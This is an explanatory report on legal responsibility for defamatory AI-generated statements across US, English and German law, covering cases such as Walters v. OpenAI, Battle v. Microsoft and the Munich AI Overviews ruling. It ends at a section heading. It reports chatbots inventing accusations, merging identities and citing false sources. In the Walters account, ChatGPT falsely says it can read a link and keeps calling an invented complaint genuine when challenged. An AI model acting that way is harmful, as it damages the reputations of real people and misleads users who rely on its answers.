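# Publisher responsibility for AI-generated statements

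## How the law assigns responsibility for published falsehoods, and how AI systems produce them

Defamation is the legal wrong of harming someone's reputation with a false statement of fact. Lawyers in English-speaking countries have traditionally divided it into libel, for writing and other lasting forms, and slander, for speech. The publisher is responsible for it, which in law means anyone who communicates a statement as their own or repeats it with responsibility for its content. This includes a national newspaper, but also a shopkeeper who writes to one customer that another is a thief.

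Organisations now publish a good deal of text that no person wrote. Search engines place machine-written summaries above their results, companies run chatbots on their websites, and some newsrooms draft copy with language models. Sometimes that text contains false claims about real people and firms, such as that a person embezzled money or that the state is suing a firm. Courts and legislatures made most of their rules about published falsehoods with human writers in mind, and people who find such claims about themselves are now suing under those rules.

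### What a claimant has to show

In the United States the usual starting point is the Restatement of Torts, a summary of judge-made law by the American Law Institute (ALI), a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. No legislature enacted it, but courts lean on it heavily. A handout from Yale Law Tech (2021) reprints the relevant sections of the second edition. A claim needs a false and defamatory statement concerning another person, an unprivileged publication of it to a third party, and fault amounting at least to negligence, which means a failure to take the care a reasonable person or firm would take. It also needs harm, which the law presumes for some kinds of statement and makes the claimant prove for others. ("Unprivileged" excludes occasions that the law specially protects, such as certain reports of court proceedings.)

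A defamation claim requires a factual statement that can be verified, as Lyrissa Lidsky, one of the two law professors drafting the Restatement's third edition, explains in The ALI Adviser's *Project Spotlight*. Calling someone "a terrible builder" is an opinion, but the claim that "the attorney general has sued this builder" can be checked. The statement must also be defamatory, which the Restatement defines as tending to lower the person in the community's estimation or to deter others from dealing with them. If a chatbot gets a politician's birthplace wrong, its statement is false but probably not defamatory.

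The statement must concern an identifiable person or firm, but it need not contain a name. According to the Digital Media Law Project, it is enough that people who know the person will recognise who is meant. The statement must also reach somebody else. Lidsky gives the example of a telephone call in which she tells a man that he is a criminal. She has not defamed him, because nobody else's opinion of him has changed. By the same logic, a false chatbot answer that only its subject reads is not yet a publication.

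The third edition is still in progress. ALI's members approved a first draft at their 2026 meeting, subject to amendments, according to ALI's *Torts*. The draft merges libel and slander into a single wrong with one set of elements and requires fault whatever form the words take, according to an excerpt in The ALI Adviser's *Why Unify Libel and Slander*. If courts adopt it, the same test will apply to an answer whether a voice assistant reads it aloud or it appears on a screen.

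### Truth and fault in the United States, England and Germany

Countries differ on who should lose a libel case when neither side can prove whether the statement was true. The leading American case is the US Supreme Court's *Philadelphia Newspapers, Inc. v. Hepps* (1986). The Philadelphia Inquirer had run five articles linking the businessman Maurice Hepps to organised crime. Pennsylvania law presumed that a defamatory statement was false unless the defendant proved it true. The court struck down that presumption for claims against the media over speech of public concern, so the claimant must prove the statement false. It conceded that some people with valid libel claims would lose under this rule. But the opposite rule would punish some true speech, and the court read the Constitution as favouring the speaker when the evidence is evenly balanced.

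The same opinion summarizes the American rules on fault. Public officials and public figures must prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person suing over a matter of public concern can recover for actual damage under a lower standard, which each state may set as long as it requires some fault, but must prove actual malice to get presumed or punitive damages.

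English law puts the burden of proving truth on the defendant, who must show under the UK Parliament's *Defamation Act 2013* (2013) that the statement's meaning is substantially true. The claimant does not have to prove fault, which is not among the elements of a claim that LexisNexis lists. The defendant's care can still matter, because there is a defence if the statement was on a matter of public interest and the defendant reasonably believed that publishing it served that interest. A threshold of serious harm, which for a business means serious financial loss, protects defendants from trivial claims. Mayhew (2019), in *Lachaux versus Independent*, reported the UK Supreme Court's ruling that claimants must show that such harm has happened or is likely, and cannot rely only on the words' tendency to cause it.

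Germany also makes the speaker prove a damaging factual claim, but it gives more protection to speakers who have researched the claim honestly. The main authority is the Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 25 October 2005* (2005). In 1996, a Berlin politician said on television that the premier of a neighbouring state had served the East German secret police for over twenty years under a code name. The secret police's files did list the premier as a collaborator, but the courts could not establish what he had actually done. Under the order, when the truth of a claim cannot be established, a speaker may still make it after sufficiently diligent research if it is of considerable public concern. The more serious the accusation, the stricter the duty of care. The speaker must also disclose that the research did not confirm the claim, and may not present a claim as true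 if they know it is disputed.

In Germany, the test also depends on the remedy. A court deciding on damages for a past statement must adopt a harmless reading if it cannot plausibly rule that reading out. A court deciding whether to forbid repetition considers every harmful reading that is not far-fetched, because the speaker can be clearer next time. According to German materials at the University of Texas School of Law, a publisher is the right defendant for an injunction regardless of fault, but liability in damages generally depends on fault. For a formal correction, the burden of proof shifts to the claimant, who must prove the statement false, according to Grün and Prinz in *Germany Media Law Guide*.

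The burden of proof probably matters less for AI text than its place in the textbooks suggests. It decides a case only when the evidence is inconclusive. In most AI defamation cases so far, nobody disputes that the statement was false, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel observes in *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026). If a model invents a lawsuit, for example, court dockets will show no record of it. The differences over fault are likely to matter more.

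### The newspaper, the bookshop and the web forum

A newspaper chooses its words, or chooses to print someone else's, and answers for them as publisher.

The Restatement's second edition treats a bookshop as a distributor, someone who only delivers or transmits what another person published. A distributor is liable only if it "knows or has reason to know" that the material is defamatory. "Reason to know" means having information from which a person of reasonable intelligence would conclude that it is. The shop has no duty to investigate the thousands of books its staff have not read. Robert Post, Lidsky's co-drafter, describes this in modern terms as notice and takedown, meaning that once somebody tells a library that a book defames them, the library must pull it or be prepared to defend a lawsuit. He says that the third edition changes this rule to allow for newer kinds of communication.

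The English Act gives the operator of a web forum a defence if it did not post the statement itself. The claimant can defeat the defence by showing all three of the following: they could not identify the person who posted the statement, they sent the operator a notice of complaint, and the operator failed to respond as the regulations require. The defence also fails if the operator acted with malice, but not merely because it moderates posts. Section 230 in the United States and the European Union's hosting privilege also protect those who host users' posts, but under different rules.

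Bookshops and forums get this lighter treatment because the statement came from someone else, whom the claimant can usually sue. English courts can hear a claim against someone who was not the author, editor or publisher only if suing one of those is not reasonably practicable. This scheme is a poor fit for a sentence generated by a language model, since there may be no human author to sue instead of the company that displayed it.

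### Why repeating a libel is itself libel

In England, a newspaper that reports a former colleague's claim that a councillor took bribes has to prove the bribery. Accurately quoting the colleague is no defence. The British government's explanatory notes to the *Defamation Act 2013* (2013) call this the repetition rule and describe it as long-standing common law, which the Act preserves by focusing on the meaning the statement conveys. Under the American Restatement, anyone who repeats a defamatory statement, apart from mere distributors, is similarly liable as if they had originally published it. Section 186 of the German Criminal Code, in the translation on the legal database juris, covers whoever "asserts or disseminates" a damaging fact, and civil courts apply the same principle.

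Under this rule, anyone who publishes summaries cannot excuse a falsehood by attributing it to news reports. Suppose an AI system summarizes three news stories about a surgeon. If one of the stories is false and the summary repeats it, the summary repeats a libel, even with the words "according to news reports." If all three stories are accurate but the summary adds a false claim, the falsehood originates in the summary, and the attribution is false as well.

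There are exceptions, but they depend on accuracy. The English Act gives a form of privilege to a "fair and accurate" summary of documents that courts make available and of notices that governments issue for the public's information. It also relaxes the duty to verify for an accurate and impartial account of a dispute in which the claimant took part. German courts let a speaker rely on uncontested press reports if the reports support the statement and the speaker knows of no doubts about them. A summary that reports a charge as a conviction would presumably lose all of these protections because it is inaccurate.

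### How a language model comes to state a falsehood about a person

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word from patterns in its training data. It does not retrieve a stored record about the person it describes. Many products now run a web search first and feed the results to the model, which gives it better material, but the model still composes the sentences. Quinn Emanuel explains that where reliable information is missing, the model fills the gap, often in the same authoritative tone. If a sentence begins with a name and the words "was accused of", the model will complete it with a plausible offence.

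Sometimes a false statement has no source at all. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to summarise a legal complaint involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. The output named the radio host Mark Walters as a defendant accused of embezzling from the organisation. Walters had no part in the case, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. Further prompts produced more invented details.

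Merging is harder to spot because each piece can be true. Microsoft's Bing search engine displayed an AI summary that merged Jeffery Battle, an aerospace educator, with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. The summary introduced the educator by his professional nickname, then followed the word "However" with an eighteen-year sentence for seditious conspiracy. Someone checking each fact separately would have found a real educator and a real conviction, but the summary wrongly presented the two men as one.

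A model can also start from a real document and overstate it. *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, a post on the American law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes claims that Sergii Grybniak has brought against Google and X. The US Securities and Exchange Commission had accused him of fraud and of selling unregistered securities. A federal court found the registration violation but left the fraud allegations for trial, and he then settled without admitting or denying them. According to his complaints, AI outputs from both companies stated that a federal court had ruled that he committed securities fraud. The post's view is that the outputs seem right about the regulator's position but wrong about the court's. It adds that such complaints are common in libel cases against newspapers. Among AI cases, these are also the most likely to involve a dispute over truth, because the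 defendant can argue that the gist was right.

The remaining kind of error is a false statement with a citation. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google in March 2025 over an AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows above its search results. The summary stated that the Minnesota attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. The company alleges that there was no such lawsuit and that the sources cited beside the claim did not support it. The statement resembles the Walters output, but the citation makes it appear sourced, and a reader may not click through to check. In another suit against Google, the activist Robby Starbuck alleges that its chatbots attributed accusations against him to sources that do not exist.

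### Developer, deployer and user

Several parties are usually involved between the model and the person whose reputation suffers. The developer trains the model. The deployer is the organisation that shows the system's output to users or the public, whether or not it built the model. The user types the question and may pass the answer on. Google is both the developer and the deployer of its AI Overviews, while a bank that runs a customer chatbot on a model licensed from OpenAI is only a deployer.

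Responsibility can spread from an AI platform to those who republish its output, as a hypothetical from the law firm Haynes Boone illustrates. A reporter writing about a college football player asks an AI platform about his life off the field. The answer includes an arrest for drunk driving and a credible accusation of cheating at school, both of which concern another player with the same name. The reporter includes them in the article without checking, and the player sues the reporter, the newspaper and the platform. The platform's answer was one publication, and although it reached only the reporter, one reader can be enough if the law treats the platform as the speaker. The article was a second publication, to everyone who read the paper. The newspaper also became a deployer by putting the output before the public, and under the repetition rule it cannot escape responsibility by attributing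 the claims to the platform. Republishers may even be easier to hold liable than the platform because, as Quinn Emanuel point out, the prompts, the output and the user's next steps leave a record from which a court can judge whether the user had reason to doubt the claim.

The platform's own position is less settled. In *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, Eugene Volokh reprints a review of his work by John Goldberg, a Harvard tort scholar. Goldberg is persuaded that companies offering these models are substantially more exposed to defamation claims than traditional internet platforms, but he is less sure that claimants will recover much, particularly when they cannot show who saw the output.

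Whoever has to answer for an AI-generated statement, or judge whether a deployer has done so, can take the legal questions in this order:

1. Whose statement is it? If the deployer only passed on another person's words, the lighter rules for distributors and hosts may apply.
2. Would readers take it as a factual claim about an identifiable person or firm, and is that claim false?
3. Was the deployer at fault, to the degree that the country and the type of claimant require? For a German injunction this question drops out.
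4. Who saw the statement, what harm followed, and which remedy fits that harm?

A "no" to an early question often makes the later ones unnecessary, though not for a newspaper or broadcaster, whose professional codes can cover errors that damaged nobody's reputation. Checking text beforehand and correcting it afterwards also matter to these questions. A deployer's checks are part of the evidence about its care, and ignoring a complaint can count against the deployer if the system keeps producing the same falsehood.

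## Deciding whether the statement is the deployer's own

On 28 May 2026 the Munich I Regional Court (*Landgericht*, LG) ruled that the text of Google's AI Overviews is Google's own content. Its judgment, LG München I (2026), works through the attribution test in detail, and much of the reasoning applies to other deployers.

### Why the Munich court treated AI Overviews as Google's own content

The claimants were a publishing house with twelve imprints and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. In January 2026 a user searched Google for the name of the publisher's online shop followed by "Betrugsmasche" (scam), which Google's autocomplete suggests after the shop's name. The AI Overview began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It listed signs of the supposed scam: customers who unknowingly took out paid subscriptions,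 digital content that stayed locked after payment, unanswered phone calls and a company that kept changing its name. It then gave advice on refusing payment and finding a lawyer. Six days later another search produced a different text with a new accusation about unexpected bills for "Premium Gold packages" after phone calls that many customers could not remember.

The overviews had confused the publishers with other firms. Both cited a law firm's warning that did not mention the claimants.

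Under German law, a party can be liable to an injunction without being at fault. Liability is direct if the party causes the infringement itself and indirect if it willingly contributes to someone else's. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that courts had long treated ordinary search engines as indirect contributors, liable only after someone notifies them of a manifest infringement. A search company becomes directly liable if it adopts other people's content as its own. The test is whether a sensible average user would think the company has visibly taken responsibility for the content, and courts should be cautious about concluding that it has.

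The Munich court first considered the form of the text. A results page shows links and short previews of other people's words, while the overview answered the query in its own words and used a structure (summary, signs of the scam, what to do) that none of the cited pages had. The court gave even more weight to the content. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other firms or accused them of switching names, so these claims first appeared in the overview. The court also reasoned that Google had to accept the results as its own because it had introduced the AI, offered it to users, and was the only one able to influence its algorithms.

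These grounds do not always occur together. Suppose an overview accurately summarizes a forum post that accuses a plumber of overcharging. The wording and the system are still Google's, but the accusation comes from the forum. Under the judgment, Google would apparently be responsible for this too. Some of the claims about the publishers, such as the unanswered telephone, may have come from customer reviews. The court held that Google had adopted these claims as well, because it used the reviews to make new statements that did not appear in them in that form. This is stricter than one would expect from the court's emphasis on invented claims, but it fits the rule that whoever repeats a libel is responsible for it.

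### Why earlier rulings on search and autocomplete did not protect Google

Google relied on two rulings by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In the 2018 ruling, which concerned search results, the court said that nobody could reasonably expect a search engine to check every page before listing it. It reasoned that people need search engines to cope with the mass of data online, and that a general duty to check would threaten the engines' existence. The operator also has no contact with the people who wrote the pages. It therefore has to act only when a specific complaint alerts it to an infringement that is obvious at first sight.

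The Munich court thought AI Overviews were different on each point. Google can check an overview against the pages behind it without contacting anybody. People also don't need overviews to use the internet, since the links already make the data manageable. Vetrugno finds this the sharpest part of the reasoning, because the privilege loses its justification if the feature is dispensable. This part may also weaken the most over time, since users could come to depend on AI answers as they did on links. A court would then have to rely on the other reasons.

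The 2013 ruling on autocomplete was a closer precedent, because Google's own program combines the words it suggests. The Federal Court had held Google responsible for its suggestions in principle, but required it to act only once it knew of a possible infringement. The Munich court distinguished autocomplete, which suggests a question, from an overview, which formulates an answer. It also rejected Google's argument that users can check the links, because an overview is complete and understandable without them.

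The court was also concerned about a gap in protection. The publishers could not get an order against the cited websites, which had never made the accusations. If Google had to act only on obvious infringements, nobody would have to withdraw a false statement that takes some investigation to disprove.

The court was willing to consider a duty to check that starts only with a complaint. It did not have to decide this, because the publishers had complained and Google had still not compared the overview with its sources. The judgment is therefore weaker authority for liability that begins when a statement is first displayed than the label "direct" suggests.

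The hosting privilege failed for the same reason as the search privilege. Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act protects services that store information provided by their users, but Google was doing more than storing. Even a service that only stored information might not have escaped this lawsuit, because the publishers wanted only an order to end an infringement, which Article 6 still allows national courts to issue. The privilege matters more when a claimant wants damages.

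### Why the court gave an algorithm's opinion less protection

The court treated part of the disputed text, "known for dubious business practices", as an opinion, even though it contains a factual core (that many people know of such practices). German law protects opinions generously, including exaggerated and unreasoned ones, and Google could in principle invoke that protection as a foreign company. But the court gave the protection less weight because an algorithm had produced the opinion, which did not express any person's conviction. The court saw AI search mainly as a business activity and only secondarily as a contribution to public debate.

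The court treated the overview as Google's statement when it assigned liability, but hardly as Google's opinion when it weighed free speech. These positions are in some tension, but they are compatible if responsibility comes from publishing words, while the extra protection for opinions comes from somebody holding them. A critic could reply that readers have an interest in receiving evaluations whoever writes them, an interest the court did not discuss at length. The result probably did not depend on this point, because the overview's opinion rested mainly on a nonexistent link with the other firms, and the court considered that a separate reason to give it little protection.

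### The limits of the Munich judgment

This was an interim injunction from a court of first instance. The publishers only had to make their case credible, which they did partly with a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other firms. The case did not involve damages.

The court also refused two of the prohibitions the publishers wanted. The first concerned an alleged collaboration with a debt-collection company. The court did not think this claim damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers had offered no evidence that it was false. The second concerned the claim that the publishers sold subscriptions by dubious means and used debt collection. The court said that neither overview contained this claim and that it was at most a conclusion readers might draw. That is puzzling, because the first overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends with a warning about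 a known scheme that does exactly these things. The publishers had to pay a fifth of the court costs.

Google announced an appeal on 12 June 2026, according to Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026). *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) quotes the company's view that the case concerns "specific and narrow errors" and not the basic way overviews display web content. The company describes the facts fairly, but the court's reasons concern how overviews are composed, and most of them would apply to any overview. No appeal decision had appeared by early December 2026.

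A second court has since followed Munich. In September 2026 the Aachen Regional Court prohibited statements about a doctor in Google's AI Mode, a part of the search engine where an AI writes longer answers (Pfitzer, 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). The answers attributed a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment lawsuits to the doctor, all of which concerned another former professor. The Aachen court adopted Munich's argument that such answers are new statements which the operator can check. It also relied on Google having declined to act after the doctor complained twice, so this case does not settle liability before a complaint either. The court remarked that Google would have discovered the error if it had put the doctor's objections to its own AI. That seems optimistic, since a model may also agree with a baseless objection.

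### The Berlin court's opposite view

Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court took nearly the opposite view of the same product. In LG Berlin II (2026), users who asked for "scent twins" of well-known perfume brands received AI answers that named cheaper imitations and linked to their sellers. A company from the perfume group behind the brands sued Google for trademark infringement and unfair competition, and lost on both claims.

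The Berlin court described the AI text as merely "a new search result format". It thought users understand the AI to be summarising other people's content and do not expect Google to create its own. For that reason, the court held, Google does not need to distance itself from the text. The court also denied that Google steers the answers. In its view, they depend on which third-party information matches the query, according to patterns the AI has recognised.

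The legal question was different. The test in trademark law is whether a company uses a sign in its own commercial communication, and a company can make a statement about a brand without doing that. The facts also differed. The law firm SKW Schwarz observes that the Berlin texts largely stayed within what the ordinary results below them showed, whereas the Munich overviews went well beyond their sources. A lawyer could therefore follow both judgments by treating a faithful summary as a search result and an unfaithful one as Google's own statement.

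This removes only part of the conflict, because the courts also disagree about what users think they are reading and who controls the text. Those factual questions matter under almost any attribution test. Vetrugno sees the German rulings as converging, but he does not discuss the Berlin judgment. The Munich court has the better argument on control. Google decided that a system should compose answers, even though it does not select every source by hand, and the Berlin judgment mentions instructions that govern how the system summarises pages. Google can change those instructions or switch the feature off.

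### Chatbots run by companies that are not publishers

Attribution is simpler when no search results surround the text. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers users of the social network X from its own account. In August 2025 it replied to a German user with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on state funding. The list included the campaign group Campact, with the remark that a high share of its money came from federal funds. The reply cited parliamentary reports and a news programme as sources. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly.

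LG Hamburg (2025), an order of the Hamburg Regional Court dated 23 September 2025, prohibited the claim about Campact. The court attributed the claim to xAI in only two sentences, reasoning that xAI operates the account and must answer for the statements on it, and that it had in any case adopted them by presenting them there. This reasoning did not depend on whether the claim went beyond its sources. Grok's posts appear under an account name, as a person's do, which may explain why the court discussed attribution so briefly. But xAI had filed no response, so nobody argued for treating the posts differently, and another court could reasonably give the order less weight for that reason.

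Air Canada had earlier tried a bolder defence, arguing that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt needed a flight after a grandmother's death and consulted the chatbot on the airline's website. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot suggested that passengers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare after travelling. Air Canada's staff later said the airline did not allow this.

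The tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, took Air Canada's argument to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the tribunal's reply that this was "a remarkable submission". The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and would not otherwise have taken a last-minute flight at full fare. It awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars plus interest and fees, according to Business Law Today, which notes that the ruling was not a court decision.

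Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, in which the person misled by a statement sues for the resulting loss. In a libel case, the person the statement describes sues, and the rules on fault and harm are different. But both kinds of case first require deciding whether the company made the statement, and the tribunal's answer does not depend on the type of claim. It held Air Canada responsible for the words on its website even though the airline had not presented itself as a publisher.

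The Higher Regional Court of Hamm, a German appeal court, reasoned in the same way on 12 May 2026 in a case against Aesthetify, which offers cosmetic treatments such as Botox injections. The company's website chatbot had said that its two managing directors held specialist medical titles, which they did not. The judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued, records that the company's own pages had never described them as specialists. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* reports that the court considered the chatbot's answers the firm's own conduct, in breach of competition law.

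The company argued that the chatbot was a third party. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) compares the rejection of this defence with the Air Canada decision, and describes both as early signs that judges will treat a chatbot's answers like the fixed text on a website. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the Hamm ruling was not final in June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. The appeal may produce that court's first ruling on whether a chatbot's answers are the deployer's own statements.

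### How Section 230 applies to text that a model writes

Section 230 gives American deployers a possible defence that has no real German equivalent. Under it, no provider or user of an online service counts as "the publisher or speaker" of information from "another information content provider". The statute defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. One statement can therefore have several content providers, and a company that helped to create it is not protected.

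Whether Section 230 applies matters much more than whether the hosting privilege does, because courts have generally held since *Zeran v. America Online*, a 1997 federal appeal decision, that Section 230's protection continues after a complaint. If it covers an AI summary, the deployer could keep displaying a false claim about a surgeon even after receiving proof that the claim is false.

Courts usually decide whether a service helped to develop content by asking whether it contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008). A flat-sharing website required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. The appeals court held that the site had helped to develop this allegedly discriminatory content, but was not responsible for what users wrote in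 an open comments box. The court also said that a website keeps its protection if it corrects the spelling in a user's post, but loses it if it deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a work of art, because that edit turns an innocent message into a libel.

When a model invents an accusation, this test seems to go clearly against the company. The embezzlement claim against Mark Walters first appeared in ChatGPT's answer, so OpenAI could not have been passing on another content provider's information. The accusation was not in any of the text the model drew on, so it would not help the company to argue that a model is a neutral tool that recombines other people's text. The statute also removes protection from a company that created the information only in part.

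The defence is stronger for a close summary. In *Kimzey v. Yelp* (2016), an appeals court protected a review site that had turned its users' ratings into an overall star rating. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), another protected Google when it turned the false addresses of fraudulent locksmiths into pins on a map. Both companies had changed the form of the information, but any falsehood came from someone else. An AI summary that condenses a false newspaper story without adding to it might also be protected, because the accusation would still come from the newspaper even though the wording was new.

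The weak point in this argument is the word "creation". Courts worked out the material-contribution test mainly to decide what it means to *develop* information that somebody else started. Composing a sentence is arguably creation in the ordinary sense, whatever its sources. If a court reads the statute this way, Section 230 does not protect even an accurate summary of a libellous article, and the ordinary rule on repetition applies.

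The early chatbot cases did not test either reading. OpenAI won the Walters case in a Georgia court in 2025 without relying on Section 230. That year a federal court in Florida allowed most of a mother's claims over her son's death to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, which had not raised Section 230 at that stage. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content goes beyond what the law protects, and Ron Wyden and Christopher Cox, the two politicians who wrote it, have said that it does not cover such output. Courts do not have to follow a justice's remark at a hearing or what legislators say about a law decades after writing it.

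### Summaries that merge or overstate their sources

The difficult cases lie between invention and faithful summary. Deciding them requires finding the words that make the statement defamatory and checking whether any document the system retrieved contains them.

In *Battle v. Microsoft*, the case of the aerospace educator and the convicted terrorist with nearly the same name, each fact had a source. An older ruling on search previews shows that such cases can be hard to decide. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Google's preview of a legal publication placed a man's name directly after words about indecency with a child, because the publication had listed two unrelated cases one after the other. The appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google, which had only trimmed and formatted someone else's text.

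Microsoft could argue that Bing, too, only placed two accurate entries next to each other, and that a hurried reader of ordinary search results might also have confused the two men. But Bing joined the entries with "However" and used only the surname in the second sentence, which combined two biographies into one. No source had done that. Under the *Roommates.com* test, this connection is what makes the text defamatory, and it came from Microsoft's system. The argument against Microsoft seems strong, but no court has ruled on it. A federal judge in Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration in 2024.

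Sergii Grybniak's two suits are harder because the sources are so close to the disputed statement. The Volokh Conspiracy counts them as the eighth and ninth AI libel claims in American courts. The outputs cited a court ruling on fraud, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had only alleged fraud, and the court had ruled only on his failure to register a sale of crypto tokens. In his complaints, he adds that the settlement, which included a $100,000 penalty, was based on a registration rule and two rules that require only negligence.

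If the systems took this claim from a news site that had already misread the settlement, Google and X could say they had passed on someone else's mistake. If the systems had only the SEC's press release and the court documents, the reference to a court ruling on fraud was their own addition. Like the deleted "not", the addition makes an accurate report false, here by presenting an allegation as a judgment. The mistake is easy to make because the press release describes the fraud allegations, the partial ruling and the settlement in quick succession. That matters to fault, but it does not make the SEC the author of the sentence. Grybniak also alleges that the outputs continued after he had told both companies about the errors. This would help him on fault if the statements are the companies' own, but probably not if Section 230 applies.

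Under the Munich reasoning, Google would presumably be responsible for all of these versions, including the one copied from a mistaken news site, because it had reformulated the claim. A Munich court could therefore treat a summary as Google's own statement while an American court attributed the same summary to someone else. A deployer that operates in both places cannot rely on a faithful summary of its sources to avoid responsibility.

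### When a firm deploys another company's model

Most companies that run a chatbot, unlike Google or xAI, license the model from a developer, and may be tempted to send complaints there.

The rulings on chatbots give them little reason to expect that this will work. xAI was responsible because it operated the account, Air Canada because the chatbot was part of its website, and Aesthetify because the answers counted as its own conduct. None of these reasons depends on who trained the model. The Munich court's argument from control is harder to apply to a licensed model, because the court assumed that one company decides both whether to offer the AI and how its algorithms work. The deployer of a licensed model chooses where the chatbot appears, what instructions and documents it receives and whether an answer reaches the user, while the developer decides how the model is trained and usually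 does not disclose how it works. The deployer can still check an answer against its own documents or withdraw the chatbot, which is most of what the Munich court expected of Google.

The developer may be liable as well. German law extends indirect liability to anyone who willingly contributes to an infringement and has the legal means to prevent it. This rule might cover a developer that learns of a false claim about a person and can block it but does nothing. None of the German rulings so far, however, concerned a developer separate from the deployer. The person harmed may also have good reason to approach the developer, because even if one company removes its chatbot, the same model can produce the same falsehood on another company's website.

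In the United States, Section 230 could divide responsibility differently. If the developer's model wrote the sentence, the deployer can argue that the information came from "another" content provider, the developer. *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998) is a similar precedent. Although the internet company America Online paid the gossip columnist Matt Drudge $3,000 a month for his reports and kept the right to remove or change them, a federal court held that Section 230 protected the company when Drudge falsely accused a White House aide of beating his wife. The aide could still sue Drudge. By analogy, the claimant in an AI case would have to sue the developer.

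The analogy works best for a deployer that displays a model's answers unchanged. America Online did not help write the report, but most deployers give the model instructions and documents to use. If these contributed to the falsehood, the deployer helped develop it and would lose the protection under the *Roommates.com* test. A court might also doubt that a software supplier is like a columnist, who knew what he was writing and about whom.

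The developer and the deployer can agree in advance who will pay for such claims. For example, the developer might promise to reimburse the deployer. The person defamed is not a party to that agreement, so it does not prevent them from suing either company.

Suppose a bank's chatbot, running on a licensed model, describes a local builder as a convicted fraudster. If the error was in a file the bank uploaded, the bank supplied the falsehood and the model repeated it. If the file correctly reported a charge and the model changed it to a conviction, the error arose in the developer's product, but the bank still presented it to a customer. Under the German and Canadian reasoning, the builder can hold the bank responsible in both cases. Establishing the developer's share requires comparing the bank's instructions and files with the chatbot's answer, and usually only the two companies have those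 records.

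## Deciding whether readers would take the output as fact, and what a disclaimer changes

Even when a false statement is the deployer's own, it is not defamatory if no reasonable reader would take it as a claim of fact. Novelists and satirists have long relied on this rule. OpenAI has argued that the rule also protects a company that warns users its chatbot may be wrong. The main ruling on that argument is *Walters v. OpenAI*. On 19 May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia trial court granted OpenAI summary judgment, meaning she ruled without a trial because she found no factual dispute that could change the outcome.

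### What the journalist asked and what ChatGPT produced

The journalist, Frederick Riehl, edited a gun-rights news site and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation. On 3 May 2023 the foundation sued the attorney general of Washington State, and Riehl received a press release with a link to the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) gives the company's account of what he did next.

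Riehl first pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new chat, supplied only the complaint's web address, and got a reply that ChatGPT had no internet access and could not read documents. When he entered the address again, the output contained an apology and a summary of the supposed document, which was now about embezzlement by an unnamed treasurer of the foundation. He asked once more whether ChatGPT could read the link. The answer was yes, and it included a name for the treasurer, Mark Walters.

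Riehl had been friends with Walters for more than a decade and knew that he had never been the foundation's treasurer. He asked ChatGPT for the paragraph about Walters, and it generated one. He searched online for the accusation and found nothing, and the case number in the output belonged to an unrelated case. When he asked for news reports, the reply stated that ChatGPT's knowledge ended in September 2021. He then called the foundation's head, Alan Gottlieb, who told him the story was made up. When Riehl then challenged ChatGPT, the output still described the document as a genuine complaint against Walters. He never published the accusation. The next day he and Walters both entered the same prompts and could not reproduce the error.

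OpenAI had warned him in several places. He accepted its terms of use when he opened his account in January 2023, and again on the day of the chat, when he bought a subscription. The terms said that output might not accurately reflect real people, places or facts, and advised users to check it. According to another OpenAI filing, the terms also made users responsible for whatever they published. A notice at login mentioned "misleading or incorrect information". The line "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts" appeared directly under the text box.

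The two sides disagreed about what Riehl believed. OpenAI cited his testimony that he knew immediately that the summary was wrong, that ChatGPT had given him "flat-out fictional" answers before, and that he was always sceptical of it. *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (Walters, 2025) quoted other parts of the same testimony, in which Riehl called the output "very convincing" and said, "I'm clearly suspecting Mark Walters at this point". He had also consulted his business partner, who thought the accusation could be true and suggested calling Gottlieb. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that Riehl had at one point suspected that ChatGPT was describing another lawsuit against Walters, which it had found in non-public files.

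These accounts are compatible. Riehl knew from the start that the output did not match the complaint he had asked about, but he apparently did not rule out the accusation itself until he spoke to Gottlieb.

### The three grounds on which OpenAI won

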